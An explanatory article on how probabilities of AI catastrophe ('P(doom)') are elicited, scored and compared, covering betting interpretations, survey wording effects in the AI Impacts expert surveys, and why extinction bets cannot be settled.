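# Eliciting and comparing probabilities of AI catastrophe when the outcome cannot settle the bet

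## What these probabilities are, and why the outcomes cannot settle them

P(doom) is a person's stated probability that artificial intelligence (AI) will cause an existential catastrophe. Some people mean human extinction, while others include futures in which humanity survives but permanently loses control of its affairs. AI safety researchers routinely exchange these figures and often explain them in terms of bets and prediction markets. For example, someone whose P(doom) is 10% would pay ten cents for a ticket worth a dollar if the catastrophe happened. Nobody could cash that ticket, and for many versions of the claim nobody will ever be able to tell whether it won.

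Probabilities of AI catastrophe reached a mass audience in September 2026. On 8 September Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and wrote on X that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend), replied that Coxon was right and added, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." Axios reproduced the reply in *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). Coxon's post passed 100 million views within days. Fortune (2026) compared this with 6.1 million for a similar post about a resignation from OpenAI in 2024. Gaydio reported that the British politician Darren Jones cited Hubinger's comments in a letter calling for a multinational AI treaty. The Pentagon rejected the warning, according to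 The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it*.

It is not obvious what Hubinger was asserting. AI has never wiped out a species, so he cannot have been reporting an observed rate. He called the risk from present models low and did not explain how later ones would kill everyone, as GDN Online noted. The Axios article that reported his words described the warnings as "impossible to validate or appraise". Gold (2026) objected in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes* that the public treats a percentage from an "alignment science lead" as an expert estimate, although no field has a track record of predicting AI-caused extinction. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who himself gives a probability of 10–20%, has said that anyone who estimates such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess" (quoted in Scribner, 2026, *Here's how AI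 could kill us all*).

People nevertheless use these guesses in calculations. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026), the mathematician Timothy Gowers estimates that if mathematicians could lower the probability of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, they would save over eight million lives in expectation. That calculation makes sense only if the guess behaves like a probability. But inside a lab, 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), even though almost no passenger would board a plane with a 10% chance of crashing.

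### From a forum comment to the Senate

The term p(doom) is older than the present AI boom, and the first person to use it was apparently a sceptic. In May 2009 the programmer Tim Tyler, commenting on the forum LessWrong, wondered why p(doom) had "been so consistently overestimated", and suggested that people who predict the end of the world may be seeking attention. He was referring to prophecies of doom in general, including the Doomsday Clock and the astronomer Martin Rees's even odds that civilisation would survive. A year later he applied the term to AI, warning against asking an organisation for its p(doom) when it wants donations to save the world.

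There are few records of the term from the next decade. The alignment researcher Rohin Shah used it in late 2021, in a series of discussions held by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation. The series ended with *Shah and Yudkowsky on alignment failures* (2022). The term came into general use in 2023, after OpenAI released GPT-4. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports a survey of 2,778 AI researchers from that October. It included a question about extinction or similarly severe disempowerment within 100 years, and the median answer was 5% and the mean 14.4%. In December the Senate majority leader, Chuck Schumer, opened a forum on AI by asking everyone present for their p(doom). A participant told Axios that answers were "all over the place", and some people declined to give one (*What to know about the last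 Senate AI forums of this year*, 2023). The habit also annoys some of the people most worried about AI. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, complains about people "ghoulishly trading p(doom) numbers at parties".

### Credence as a betting price

An insurer estimates the probability of a house fire by counting houses and fires. When there is nothing to count, a probability has to be a credence, a person's degree of belief in a claim. In 1926, the Cambridge philosopher and mathematician Frank Ramsey worked out how to measure a credence by what a person would stake on the claim. The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti independently reached a similar answer a few years later.

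A ticket pays $1 if a certain company releases a new AI model by 31 March and nothing if it doesn't. Anna would buy the ticket at any price below ten cents and sell it at any price above, so her credence in the release is 10%. As odds, this is 0.10/0.90, or 1 to 9, which means she thinks it fair to bet $1 to win $9 on the release.

Suppose Anna also sets a fair price of 95 cents for the opposite ticket, which pays $1 if there is no release. Someone can sell her both for $1.05. Exactly one of them will pay, so she gets back $1 and loses five cents whatever the company does. De Finetti proved that a person can avoid sure losses like this only by setting prices that obey the laws of probability, which here means 90 cents for the opposite ticket.

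The argument gives a credence an exact meaning but doesn't show that the credence is a good one. Prices of 10 and 90 cents are coherent, and so are prices of 0.1 and 99.9 cents. This answers part of Gold's objection, since Hubinger can have a credence of more than 10% without claiming any scientific support for it. But a listener has no reason to adopt that credence without evidence that Hubinger's credences are good. Defining credences by bets is also imperfect because a dollar matters more to a poor person than to a rich one, and some people dislike gambling at any price. Ramsey knew this and built his theory on preferences among outcomes of any kind, with money as a convenient stand-in. De Finetti insisted that an event be worded so that a bet on it can be settled without dispute, a condition that P(doom) seldom meets.

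A prediction market runs Anna's procedure with many people at once. Traders buy and sell a share that pays $1 if a claim comes true. At ten cents a share, a trader whose credence is 15% expects to make five cents on each share she buys, and one whose credence is 4% expects to make six cents on each share he sells. Buying pushes the price up and selling pushes it down, until few traders expect to profit by moving it further. Observers then treat the price as the crowd's probability, though it is only approximate because traders with more money or more appetite for risk move the price more.

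Traders receive those expected profits only when the market settles (or "resolves"), which means somebody declares the claim true or false by a rule fixed in advance and the losing side pays. Without settlement, a share is worth whatever the next buyer will pay for it, and that buyer has to guess what the one after will pay, so nothing ties the price to the claim.

### Scores and calibration

Instead of betting, forecasters can state probabilities that someone scores later, but some scoring rules encourage them to misreport what they believe. Suppose the penalty is the absolute difference between the stated probability and the outcome, with 1 for true and 0 for false. A person with a credence of 10% who states p expects a penalty of 0.1(1 − p) + 0.9p. This is smallest at p = 0, so she does best by reporting 0% instead of 10%.

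Under a proper scoring rule, stating one's true credence gives the best expected score. There are many, and two are standard. Write p for the stated probability and o for the outcome, 1 or 0:

- Brier score: (p − o)², where lower is better. The meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed it in 1950 for weather forecasts.
- Logarithmic score: ln p if the claim comes true and ln(1 − p) if it does not, where higher (closer to zero) is better.

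If a person with credence q reports probability p, their expected Brier score is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p². Its slope with respect to p is 2(p − q), which is zero only when p = q, so they minimize their expected score by reporting their actual credence. A similar calculation gives the same result for the logarithmic score. The table shows both expected scores for someone whose credence is 10%.

| Stated probability | Brier if true | Brier if false | Expected Brier | Log if true | Log if false | Expected log |
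|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.980 | 0.000 | 0.098 | −4.61 | −0.01 | −0.47 |
| 10% | 0.810 | 0.010 | 0.090 | −2.30 | −0.11 | −0.33 |
| 30% | 0.490 | 0.090 | 0.130 | −1.20 | −0.36 | −0.44 |

The Brier and logarithmic rules treat confident mistakes differently. Someone who states 0% for a claim that comes true gets a Brier score of 1, which is bad but finite, and a logarithmic score of minus infinity. This difference is large for claims whose probability may be very small.

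Calibration is judged over a forecaster's whole record. A forecaster is well calibrated if about one in ten of the claims they give 10% come true, and likewise for other probabilities. Checking this takes many claims. Even if a perfectly calibrated forecaster gives 10% to each of a hundred unrelated claims, the number that come true will usually be between 4 and 16. A forecaster can also be well calibrated but useless, for instance by giving the long-run frequency of rain as the chance of rain every day of the year.

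P(doom) concerns a single event, so there can be no track record of past outcomes to check it against. Survival until September 2036 would also be very weak evidence for a critic's estimate of 1% over Hubinger's 10%. The two estimates imply a 99% and a 90% chance of surviving the decade, so survival would favour the critic by a factor of only 0.99/0.90, or 1.1.

### Four obstacles to settlement

Bets, markets and scores all require someone to establish the outcome, and bets also require survivors to pay and collect. Claims about AI catastrophe fail to meet these requirements in four ways. A single claim can fail in several of these ways, and a remedy for one often doesn't help with another.

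**Extinction would leave no one to collect a bet.** Hubinger's claim that AI kills all humans by September 2036 is about as precise as these claims get, since it has a date and would need no panel of judges. If it is false, everyone will know in 2036 and anyone who bet against it can collect, but if it is true, no winner will be alive to be paid. A bettor who sees this will offer less than her credence for a ticket that pays if the claim is true, perhaps nothing. Scoring has the same problem. The only outcome anyone will ever record is o = 0, for which the Brier score is p², so a forecaster who stated 0% will get the best recorded score however large the danger was. A catastrophe that spared some people could have much the same effect if it destroyed the courts and the currency.

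**The date is decades away.** Isaac King's *Stop talking about p(doom)* (2024) lists many things P(doom) can mean, including the probability that AI kills us within 80 to 200 years. A bet on the 80-year version made in 2026 would run until 2106. The stakes could pass to the bettors' heirs, but the forecasters would die without learning how they did, and governments have to decide about AI long before 2106. Waiting also distorts the price. At 4% interest, a dollar due in 80 years is worth about four cents today, so a ticket that Anna believes has a 10% chance of paying that dollar would be worth less than half a cent to her. A claim with no deadline is worse still, because it can never be proven false.

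**The outcome is a matter of judgement.** Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI, wrote in the same week as Hubinger that he now saw "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term" (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*). People might well survive such an event and be able to pay their debts, but still disagree about who had won the bet. Imagine that by 2030 AI systems manage most large companies and draft most laws, while people go on voting and live comfortably. Judges would disagree about whether this was loss of control or delegation. Irreversibility is even harder to judge, because it is a claim about all later time and no observation on the settlement date can establish it. If AI systems had taken control, they might also influence the judges.

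**The claim is about what would have happened, or why something happened.** Suppose someone claims that unregulated AI would have killed most people by 2040, but governments do regulate it and no catastrophe has happened by then. One person might credit the rules while another says there was never any danger. The outcome is consistent with both views, so it can't settle a bet between them. Explanations have the same problem. People who agree that things went well may never agree on whether this was because alignment was easy or because the companies were careful. Gowers's 0.1% is also a claim of this kind, because nobody will see the world in which the mathematicians stayed out of AI safety.

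An outcome can count for or against a conditional forecast only if the condition is met. Christiano also wrote, as Axios reported, that if "we build superintelligence without more robust alignment", meaning AI far more capable than people, he expects humanity to lose control of it permanently. If somebody builds it that way, the condition is met and only the judgement about losing control remains. If nobody does, a bookmaker returns the stakes, and the forecast becomes a claim about a world that never existed. A few added words can make a forecast conditional. Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'*, summarised Hubinger's figure as the chance of extinction "without proper safeguards", but Hubinger's sentence giving the number did not include that condition. Humanity reaching 2036 would count slightly against the forecast as Hubinger wrote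 it, but with the added condition, survival in a world that had adopted proper safeguards would not count against it.

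## Stating the claim so that two people answer the same question

The words "without proper safeguards", which Maxwell added to Hubinger's figure, could have changed its meaning, and so could several other phrases. A claim about AI catastrophe has five parts: the outcome, the causal role of AI, the deadline, the conditions the speaker assumes, and whether the number allows for what the world will probably do to prevent the outcome. Two people may differ on any of these, so whether they both say 10% or one says 10% and the other 50%, their numbers alone don't show whether they agree.

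### The five parts of a claim

Sources differ on which outcomes they ask about and how they define them. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes human extinction, the irreversible collapse of civilisation, and a permanent loss of meaningful human agency. Some forecasters also ask about recoverable disasters. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) calls a risk catastrophic when it affects about 10% of the world's population, and existential when humanity could never regain its full potential. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a forecasting exercise held in 2022, used a stricter test for catastrophe, the death of at least 10% of humanity within a five-year period, and defined extinction as fewer than 5,000 people remaining. The median AI expert in the tournament gave 12% to an AI catastrophe by 2100 and 3% to extinction from AI, so a journalist could truthfully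 report either figure as the group's estimate of AI risk.

Extinction can't be more probable than the death of at least 10% of people, because any extinction would also meet that threshold. A takeover could be more or less probable than those deaths, because AI systems could seize control without killing anyone, and a virus designed with AI could kill a billion people and leave the survivors in charge. Reporters often miss these distinctions. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI wrote in September 2026 that he didn't know what his probabilities were "on literal extinction", though he saw many ways for AI to go badly. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) nevertheless included him among nine experts warning that AI "could kill us all very soon".

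**AI's causal role.** Suppose a terrorist group uses a chatbot to design that virus. An alignment researcher may leave this out of her P(doom) because the AI did what its users wanted, while a biosecurity expert would probably count it. A nuclear war that starts over an AI arms race is even harder to classify. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, dealt with this by asking 241 language models for a cause as well as a probability. He offered four causes: malicious use, competitive pressure, organisational failure and loss of control. The models chose loss of control in 88% of their answers. They probably repeat what people have written, so this is not evidence about the real cause, but the same follow-up question would show what a human forecaster had in mind.

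**Deadline.** Some people give a probability for the next three years and others for all time. Converting one into the other requires knowing how each person expects the risk to change over time. Few people who worry about AI believe the yearly risk is constant, and many expect most of the danger to come in the years when AI overtakes people. Without a person's whole timetable, we can infer only that their probability can't fall as the deadline moves later. If the risk were constant, 10% in a decade would mean about 1% a year, 3% over three years and 65% over a century.

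Forecasters often assume that somebody builds artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at practically every intellectual task. Others assume that governments don't regulate it, or that development goes as fast as it can. Suppose Anna gives a 50% chance to AGI by 2040, a 20% chance to extinction by 2040 if AGI arrives by then, and no chance to extinction otherwise. Her P(doom) is 20% if she assumes AGI and 0.5 × 0.2 = 10% if she doesn't. Both numbers follow from her beliefs, and she could switch between them in conversation without noticing.

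Even someone who states no conditions has to decide whether to predict how the world will respond to the risk or assume that things carry on as they are. Suppose Ben thinks strict international controls have a 60% chance of coming into force, and that the risk is 2% with them and 20% without them. If he allows for the controls, his answer is 0.6 × 2% + 0.4 × 20%, or about 9%. If he assumes things carry on without them, his answer is 20%. The philosopher Toby Ord is unusually clear about his choice in *The Precipice* (2020). He puts the total risk of existential catastrophe over the next century at one in six, which already allows for humanity starting to take such risks seriously, and says his estimates would have been substantially higher if he had assumed business as usual.

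A question with all five parts filled in might read: "What is the probability that fewer than 5,000 humans are alive on 31 December 2036 because AI systems acted against the wishes of the people responsible for them? Assume nothing about regulation or the pace of development, and allow for whatever governments and companies will actually do." The wording is clumsy, and it excludes takeovers that spare most people. Those takeovers need a separate question, because widening this one would bring back the ambiguity.

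### What happened when AI Impacts changed the wording

The best evidence on wording comes from the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which Katja Grace of the research organisation AI Impacts has led in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. In October 2023 Grace and colleagues wrote to about 20,000 researchers who had recently published in six leading AI venues, and 2,778 took part. Their forecasts are now dated. They expected AI to write a bestselling novel some 20 years before it could solve a long-standing open problem in mathematics. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (Klainerman, 2026) recounts that OpenAI announced an AI-generated solution to the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026. The survey's design is still useful because respondents were randomly assigned different wordings, so differences between the groups come from the wording or from chance, not from who chose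 to answer which question.

Each respondent got one of three questions about extinction. In the basic version, respondents estimated how likely it was that "future AI advances" would wipe out humanity or disempower it in a similarly severe and permanent way. The second version replaced "future AI advances" with "human inability to control future advanced AI systems", which narrows the cause to a failure of control. The third added "within the next 100 years" to the basic wording.

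Separately, all respondents had to assume that high-level machine intelligence (machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers) will exist at some point. They then divided 100% probability among five possible long-run effects on humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

| Question | Answers | Median | Mean | Gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
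| AI advances cause extinction or disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Inability to control AI causes it | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| AI advances cause it within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |
| Long-run effect "extremely bad", assuming high-level machine intelligence | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |

The 100-year deadline lowered the answers a little, as it should. The second question, about loss of control, got a higher answer than the first. It should have got a lower one, because losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI advances could cause extinction. The gap in means is probably too large to be due to chance. Naming a particular route to disaster may make it easier to imagine, and psychologists have often found that people rate a detailed story as more probable than a vaguer one that includes it.

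The doubling of the median from 5% to 10% overstates how much the answers changed. People answering such questions favour round numbers, so many say 5% or 10% and few say 7%. A rise from 47% to 51% in the share of respondents saying 10% or more was therefore enough to double the median.

The last row has a bigger discrepancy. Its mean was 9%, well below the 16.2% for the basic question, even though "extremely bad" seems to cover at least as much as extinction or permanent disempowerment, and assuming very capable machines should, if anything, raise the danger. Some respondents may think that permanent disempowerment wouldn't be so bad. A likelier explanation is that respondents had to divide 100% among five outcomes, and seeing the other four led them to put less on this one.

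Questions about dates were even more sensitive to phrasing. The pooled forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, but it didn't reach 50% for machines being able to do every occupation until 2116. These are nearly the same event, and Grace and colleagues say they don't know why the dates differ. High-level machine intelligence was also forecast to be 17 years away when the survey asked for the year by which it would have a 50% chance, but 34 years away when the survey named the years and asked for probabilities. Anyone who calculates P(doom) from a date for AGI and a risk given AGI will carry these differences into the result.

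Unless respondents are randomly assigned to different wordings, it's hard to tell what effect a change of wording had. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey at Harvard University that adapted the basic question and added the word "unimpeded" in brackets. The mean answer before the event was 50.5%, three times that of the AI researchers. The added word may have contributed, but the Harvard respondents had also chosen to attend an event about AI risk, they ticked ranges instead of writing numbers, and more than two years had passed between the two surveys.

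Wording clearly matters, but it can't account for most of the disagreement among AI researchers. The mean answers to the three extinction questions are within five percentage points of one another, but according to Kauk, the middle 90% of answers to the basic question alone ran from 0% to 70%. Some of that spread could still come from wording, since the basic question gives no deadline and doesn't mention prevention, so respondents had to make their own assumptions about both. But people who shared an opinion would have to interpret the question very differently to give answers of 0% and 70%.

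### Objections to the survey, and Grace's reply

Critics said the survey's questions pushed people towards alarm. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the survey and declined to take it. He told Scientific American (*AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*) that many questions came from an "AI-doomer" perspective, and he objected to having to assume that high-level machine intelligence will be built. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part but later regretted it because the survey asked about extinction without specifying a mechanism, the AI's capabilities or a date.

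The results don't suggest that these features raised the numbers. The question that assumed high-level machine intelligence got the lowest mean of the four, and the one that came closest to naming a mechanism got the highest. Van Erven is right that the questions are vague, but a more specific survey might well have produced more alarming answers. Dietterich's other complaint, that few respondents were doing a careful risk analysis, is harder to dismiss, and Grace largely accepts it. In AI Impacts' 2025 *FAQ*, she calls the answers rough estimates and says they are better used as a reason to do dedicated analysis than as exact numbers to act on. She defends asking anyway, partly because even rough guesses disprove the old claim that nobody working in AI was worried about extinction.

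Grace also concedes that the outcome is unclear. The survey combined extinction with "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", which captured futures that are effectively the end of humanity, but nobody can say how much of the 5% is for literal extinction. Some respondents wrote in other disasters, and she thinks the share for extinction may be low. Headlines about a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity therefore overstate what respondents said.

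People may also write 5% when they mean something far smaller. In the 2022 tournament, college graduates gave answers nearly a million times lower when the organisers first showed them examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of death by lightning, and asked for odds in the form "1 in X". Grace replies that someone whose real guess is 0.0001% would round it to 0% or 1%, not to 5%. She adds that respondents who had thought a lot about advanced AI gave similar or somewhat higher numbers than the rest. That is a fair answer to the worry about careless rounding, but it doesn't show how AI researchers would have answered in the odds format. Grace and colleagues accept that a similar effect might apply to their respondents.

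The 85% of invited researchers who never answered could also bias the results. In a comment on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, Paul Christiano roughly estimated that if researchers worried about AI were three times as likely to respond, the true share giving at least a 10% chance to extinction or something similarly bad would be about 20%, not 40%. The median would fall too. Of every 100 respondents to the question about long-run effects, 38 gave at least 10% to an extremely bad outcome, and another 20 gave between 5% and 10%. Giving each of the 38 one-third weight leaves the equivalent of 33 out of 75 respondents, or 44%, at 5% or more, so the median would drop below 5%.

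Grace doubts that the bias is nearly that large. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", and 95% of those who answered one question finished the survey. Her best evidence is that respondents who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines gave the same median of 5% on the extinction questions. People who had thought so little about the subject are unlikely to have joined the survey to warn about it.

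Some sceptics left after seeing the questions, as Dietterich did. AI Impacts puts those who left at around 15% of the people who looked, which would be roughly 490 researchers. Even if all of them would have answered below 5%, including them would lower the share giving at least 5% to an extremely bad outcome only from 58% to 49%, with the median just under 5%. The survey data can't rule out a bias among people who never opened it. Margaret Mitchell of the AI company Hugging Face ignored her invitation because she doesn't answer requests for work from strangers, and she suspects that junior researchers are more likely to reply. She also pointed out that the six venues include no conference devoted to AI ethics. Grace found that researchers from the four venues added in 2023 gave similar answers to those from the original two, but this doesn't address the absence of ethics conferences.

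### Christiano's several numbers

One person can assign very different probabilities to different versions of the claim. In his April 2023 post *My views on "doom"*, Christiano gave three main probabilities and broke each into parts.

| Claim | Probability | How it breaks down |
|---|---|---|
| AI takes over | 22% | 15% AI that humans build; 7% later AI that AI systems build |
| Most humans die within 10 years of powerful AI | 20% | 11% because of a takeover; 9% for other reasons, such as a more destructive war |
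| Humanity has irreversibly messed up its future within 10 years of powerful AI | 46% | 22% takeover; 9% deaths without a takeover; 15% other failures, such as a permanent dystopia |

By "powerful AI" he meant AI that makes human labour obsolete. The ten years in his last two figures start when that AI arrives, so those figures don't indicate how soon it will arrive. The probability also depends heavily on which outcome he is estimating. None of his three main figures is a probability of extinction. He gives 22% to a takeover and 11% to one that kills most humans, so he thinks a takeover is as likely as not to leave most people alive.

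Grey and Segerie list Christiano's P(doom) as 46% and that of Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, as 10–25%, but the two figures cover different outcomes. Christiano's 46% is his broadest figure and includes humanity making unwise commitments or driving itself crazy. Amodei's range is narrower. It comes from a 2023 interview and refers to something going catastrophically wrong on the scale of civilisation, whether through the AI itself or through people misusing it. A reader who missed this difference would conclude that Christiano was about twice as worried. If the list had used Christiano's 22% for an AI takeover, the two men would have seemed to agree, though that comparison isn't exact either, because a takeover leaves out misuse.

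Christiano warned readers not to take the figures too literally, saying that they had about half a significant figure and that he might answer 50% one day and 33% or 66% on another. His 46% for a ruined future and 22% for a takeover are imprecise, but they reflect a definite opinion that roughly half of the risk of ruin doesn't involve a takeover.

### Comparing five public statements

Readers can also use the five parts to check whether public figures disagree. The statements below date from 2025 and 2026. Hubinger's wording comes from his own post. Klainerman reports the statements by Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and Marcus Williams of OpenAI. Williams's statement is third-hand, because Klainerman took it from a news site. Amodei spoke at an Axios event in September 2025, and Christiano's remark is the one Chivers quoted in September 2026.

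| Speaker | Number | Outcome | AI's role | Deadline | Conditions | Allows for prevention? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger | Over 10% | All humans die | AI kills them; misuse or loss of control unsaid | 10 years | None stated | Unsaid |
| Irving | About 50% | Extinction | Unsaid | Unsaid | None reported | Unsaid |
| Williams | 70% | Extinction | Unsaid | 3 years | No regulation or coordinated slowdown | Not for those two measures |
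| Amodei | 25% | Things go "really, really badly" | Unsaid | Unsaid | None stated | Unsaid |
| Christiano | "Meaningful risk" | Catastrophic, irreversible loss of control | People lose control of AI | "Very near term" | None stated | Unsaid |

Hubinger's and Irving's estimates are compatible, though they seem far apart. Irving gave no deadline for his 50%, so he could also believe that the chance of extinction by 2036 is 12%. Even if he meant the next decade, 50% is consistent with Hubinger's "over 10%", which only an estimate of 10% or less could contradict.

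We can compare Hubinger's and Williams's estimates if we know r, the probability Williams gives to there being no regulation or coordinated slowdown. His unconditional probability of extinction within three years is at least 0.7r, and his ten-year probability can't be lower than that. If r is more than one in seven, his ten-year probability is above 10%, and he agrees with Hubinger's statement. If r is smaller, they might disagree, depending on how dangerous he thinks a regulated world would be. Quoting his 70% beside Hubinger's 10% without the condition makes their estimates look seven times apart.

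Irving and Amodei are the only pair whose numbers suggest a real disagreement, even though Amodei's outcome is the vaguest in the table. Human extinction would surely count as things going really badly, so Amodei's probability of extinction can't be more than 25%, while Irving's is about 50%. This assumes that both men were talking about the same period and attached no unstated conditions. If Amodei meant only the next 20 years and Irving meant all time, they might not disagree.

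Christiano's view can't be compared with any of the others, because he gave no number and people may survive a loss of control. His phrase "meaningful risk" in the very near term could mean 5% or 30%. His 2023 figure of 22% for a takeover can't be used instead, because it had no calendar deadline.

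## Finding a person's probability by comparing hypothetical bets

People who struggle to say whether their P(doom) is 5% or 15% can often say which of two events they think is more likely. Decision analysts, who help organisations make choices under uncertainty, use such comparisons to get probabilities from experts. They describe a chance event with a known probability, such as drawing a marked ball from an urn, and change that probability until the expert can't choose between betting on the draw and betting on the claim. This works well for ordinary claims, but for a catastrophe it can turn a credence of 20% into an answer of about 1%, and the usual checks won't reveal the error.

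### The urn and the probability wheel

Suppose an interviewer wants Anna's credence that a certain company will release a new AI model by 31 March. The interviewer uses a four-step procedure with imaginary prizes.

1. The interviewer describes two tickets and asks which Anna would rather have. One pays $100 on 31 March if the company has released the model. The other pays $100 on the same day if a ball drawn at random from an urn of 100 balls is marked.
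2. With one marked ball in the urn, Anna picks the ticket on the release. With 40 she picks the urn. The interviewer tries numbers in between until she has no preference, which happens at ten, so her credence is 10%.
3. Later, the interviewer starts with far too many marked balls and works down. If Anna now stops at 16, the starting point has influenced her, and her credence is somewhere around 10–16%.
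4. The interviewer repeats the comparison with a ticket that pays if the company does not release the model. Anna should have no preference at 90 marked balls, so that her answers for the claim and its negation add up to 100%.

Unlike the price she would pay for a ticket, Anna's answer doesn't depend on her wealth or her taste for gambling, because both tickets offer the same prize on the same day.

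The answers in step 4 may not add up to 100%. Daniel Ellsberg argued in 1961 that many people prefer bets with known odds to bets with unknown ones. Someone with this preference will accept fewer marked balls in exchange for either ticket on the company, and might stop at 8 for the release and 86 for no release. Those answers imply release probabilities of 8% and 14%. The interviewer could take the midpoint, but that is only a convention.

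*Probability Encoding in Decision Analysis* (Spetzler and Staël von Holstein, 1975) describes how analysts at the Stanford Research Institute ran such interviews, and *A Manual for Encoding Probability Distributions* (Staël von Holstein and Matheson, 1978) gives detailed instructions. The main tool was a spinning disk with a blue sector and an orange one, whose sizes the interviewer could adjust. The expert said whether the pointer was more likely to land on orange than the claim was to come true. The interviewer first made the orange sector much too small, then much too large, because easy questions put people at ease. Staël von Holstein and Matheson preferred the disk to an urn because people found it easier to picture. They thought it most useful for probabilities between 10% and 90%, since people can't easily tell very small sectors apart.

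The interviews usually took 30 to 90 minutes, and in about half of them the preparation took longer than the questions about probability. To bring out unstated assumptions, the interviewer would ask the expert to imagine looking back from a future in which something extreme had happened and explain how it came about. The interviewer might also ask an expert who was relying on one persuasive story to invent an equally persuasive one with the opposite ending. Staël von Holstein and Matheson warned that questionnaires filled in without an interviewer usually led to serious biases. They based this on consulting experience, not a controlled comparison, but the warning applies to surveys of P(doom), which respondents also fill in without an interviewer.

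An interviewer can also fix the probability and vary the claim, for example by asking for the year by which Anna sees a 10% chance of catastrophe. *A Comparison of Two Probability Encoding Methods* tested both approaches on continuous quantities. Fixing the quantity and asking for its probability gave slightly but consistently better answers, and most participants preferred it. This favours fixing a deadline and varying the wheel. The choice can matter a great deal, since AI Impacts asked both ways about high-level machine intelligence and got dates 17 years apart.

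### What a catastrophe does to the answer

Suppose Clara thinks there is a 20% chance that AI will cause an existential catastrophe by the end of 2036, and the interviewer offers her prizes payable on that date. In "doomed worlds", where the catastrophe happens, some people survive but there is little left to buy. An extra dollar there is worth one-twentieth as much to Clara as an extra dollar in "surviving worlds", where the catastrophe doesn't happen.

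Write p for her credence, and m_D and m_S for the value to her of an extra dollar in doomed and surviving worlds. The ticket on the catastrophe pays only in doomed worlds, so each dollar of its prize is worth p·m_D to her. If a share q of the balls is marked, the urn ticket can pay in both kinds of world, and each dollar of its prize is worth q·(p·m_D + (1 − p)·m_S). She has no preference when the two are equal, which gives

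q = p·m_D / (p·m_D + (1 − p)·m_S).

With p = 0.2, m_D = 1 and m_S = 20, q is 0.2/16.2, or about 1.2%, so the interviewer will record 1.2% for someone whose credence is 20%. The formula also gives the most Clara would agree to pay on the settlement date for a $1 ticket, about 1.2 cents, because she would pay in both kinds of world.

The effect is to multiply Clara's odds of 1 to 4 by m_D/m_S, which is 1/20, giving 1 to 80. The table shows the answers that people with three different credences would give.

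| Value of a dollar in doomed worlds, compared with surviving worlds | Credence 5% | Credence 20% | Credence 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three times as much | 14% | 43% | 96% |
| The same | 5% | 20% | 90% |
| Half | 2.6% | 11% | 82% |
| One-twentieth | 0.26% | 1.2% | 31% |
| One-thousandth | 0.005% | 0.025% | 0.9% |
| Nothing | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The first row could apply to a takeover that leaves people alive and poor but still using money. A dollar might matter more to Clara in that world than in a prosperous one, and her answer would then be too high.

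The checks in the urn procedure don't catch any of this. Clara would match a ticket on survival with an urn in which 98.8% of the balls were marked, so her two answers would add up to 100%. She would also arrive at 1.2% again if the procedure started from the other side.

Varying the prize exposes some distortions but not others. In *Do bets reveal beliefs?*, Baccelli (2015) gives the example of Mr Smith, whose wife faces an operation that will either cure or kill her. Suppose his credence in her death is 50%. If losing her would halve the value of every dollar to him, he would answer 33% for any prize. If it would instead make him more cautious, so that x dollars were worth only √x to him, he would answer 25% for a $9 prize and 9% for a $100 prize. An interviewer who tried both prizes would detect the distortion only in the second case.

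Baccelli also considers a devastated Mr Smith, who would answer 0% because no amount of money would matter to him after his wife's death. Human extinction puts every bettor in this position, so someone who is 99% sure of extinction and someone who thinks it impossible would both bet on the urn even if it contained only one marked ball.

### Why more questions about bets don't help

Clara values a bet by multiplying her credence in each kind of world by the value of what she would receive there, then adding the products. Because her choices depend only on those products, they cannot reveal her credence, as Tsakas (2025) explains in *Belief identification by proxy*. Any other credences that give each kind of world some chance would lead to the same choices if the value of money in each world were multiplied by the old credence divided by the new one, since every product would stay the same.

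David, for instance, has a credence of 1 in 81 in the catastrophe and values a dollar equally in doomed and surviving worlds. Multiplying his probability for each kind of world by the value he places on a dollar there gives products in the ratio 1 to 80. Clara's products, 0.2 × 1 and 0.8 × 20, are in the same ratio. They would therefore make the same choice between any two dollar bets of this kind, although Clara thinks the catastrophe is about 16 times as likely as David does.

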